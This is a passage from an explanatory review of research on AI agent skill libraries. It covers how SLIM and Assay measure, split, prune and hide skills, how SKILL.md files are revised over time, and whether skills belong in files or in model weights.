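| Ordinary training without skills | 67.2% |

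SLIM's library grew from 38 skills to 46 and then settled at 21, while SkillRL's grew to 73. When Skill0 removed its last skills, its success on the validation tasks fell from 92.2% to 76.6%. The poor result with random decisions is good evidence that the gain depends on the measurements and doesn't come simply from changing the library.

How often the agent used a skill was a poor guide to its value. Removing one rarely used cleaning skill lowered success on its tasks by 25 points, while removing a popular general skill lowered success by only 8. SLIM had the highest average over three training runs, but no one has tested it on a large model.

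### Skills that help on some tasks and hurt on others

An average contribution can hide opposite effects. Assay, a system from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, looks for them by switching skills on and off at random. It draws 12 random selections from the library, including each skill with probability 0.4, and runs 15 practice tasks with each selection. For skill j and task i, it calculates

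C(j, i) = success rate with skill j − success rate without it

If a skill's effect varies a lot between tasks, a model rewrites it as two versions with different conditions. Assay keeps the split only if success on the practice tasks doesn't fall. It then retires skills whose average effect is close to zero and merges near-duplicates. Splitting has to come first, since a skill that helps on half the tasks and hurts on the other half would also average zero and be retired.

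For each new task, Assay finds the eight most similar practice tasks and hides the skills that lowered performance on those tasks. In one example, an agent had to buy a coffee grinder that fitted a small countertop. The agent overlooked the size limit when it had the whole skill library, but succeeded after Assay hid two irrelevant rules, including one about checking music playback.

On 417 difficult AppWorld tasks, Assay raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 47.0% without skills to 69.3%, and GPT-5.4's from 81.1% to 85.4%. ACE, an earlier method that relies on a language model's judgement, raised DeepSeek-V3's to 63.1% but lowered GPT-5.1's from 52.5% to 49.9%, whereas Assay raised GPT-5.1's to 66.4%. Most of Assay's benefit came from hiding skills task by task, while cleaning the library as a whole contributed much less.

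The measurements behind these decisions are noisy. Each value of C compares about five runs with about seven, so its standard deviation can be as high as 0.29. Assay measures how much a skill varies by the gap between its best and worst results over 15 tasks, and a skill with no effect could show a large gap by chance. The scores on new tasks are more convincing, although part of the gain may come from five handwritten templates that the researchers added to every library.

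### What revisions do to coding agents

Maintainers usually revise skills without such measurements. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, traced the histories of 7,959 SKILL.md files and found that at least 40% had changed since they were created. In 2,608 pairs of first and latest versions, 55% of the revisions changed a rule or procedure, and 60% of the revised skills became longer. More than a third of the commits that revised a skill carried the signature of an AI agent or bot.

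The October 2026 study measured the effect of a new rule by giving models requests that needed the rule but didn't mention it. One revised skill told the agent to read an index of projects before filing a note. None of 80 answers mentioned the index with the old version of the skill, while 43 did with the new one.

Adding a rule to a skill raised compliance in single answers by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 open models. The gain came mainly from rules that named a command or file location missing from the old version. Agents working in a sandbox improved less. Judges who didn't know which version an agent had used found that correct results rose by about 10 points on average across three agents. When agents had to decide whether to open the skill, their improvement in taking the required action was only about half as large.

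The revisions did not detectably increase an agent's token use, although opening a skill at all increased it by about 50%. In one in five combinations of rule and model, the rule made the prompt longer without a detectable benefit. The models ran without extended reasoning. All these figures apply to requests that need the new rule, so they don't show whether a typical revision helps across all the requests a skill receives.

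### Files or weights

Training can also put a procedure into the model's weights, so the agent no longer has to find or read a file. *SkillCore* (2026) argues for this because only 3.2% of the runs it collected loaded a skill and then continued working.

*From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (Feng, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, which trains web agents this way. Few attempts at a long task succeed, so SCOPE saves the parts of failed runs that worked, such as reaching a shop's order page. It replays a chain of these parts to restore the agent's progress, then has the agent explore from there with notes on what failed before. Once a chain completes the task, training teaches the model to take the same actions without the notes.

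SCOPE outperformed the strongest competing methods by 3.9% to 18.6% in relative terms. A relative gain of 18.6% would raise a 40% success rate to about 47%. Its skills are recorded actions rather than SKILL.md files, and it was compared mainly with other training methods, so the results don't show that storing skills in a model's weights works better than storing them in files.

*SkillScaffold* (2026) tested more directly whether a model's weights come to encode written skills. It tracked training tasks on which skills had helped early on, and later retested the model on them without the skills. Success rates rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points on four benchmarks, though ordinary practice on those tasks could account for some of the rise.

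Training skills into a model's weights doesn't remove the problem of finding the right one. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) trained models on one skill after another and found that a model could stop matching a request to the right skill while still being able to perform that skill. When skills are stored in files, a harness developer can look at the list and correct a description.

A person can read a skill file, change one rule, undo the change, or give the file to another model, including one whose weights are private. Skill files also suit procedures that change often or come up rarely, since retraining a model for each change would be expensive. Because a skill's instructions and scripts can use the agent's permissions, users should review any third-party skill before installing it.

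Some skills may belong in the model's weights and others in skill files. On questions that required searching for facts, the model that Shen and colleagues trained with SLIM scored 41.0% with or without its skills, so the files were of little further use. On household tasks, the model scored 72.7% without its skills and 87.5% with the 21 that SLIM had kept.
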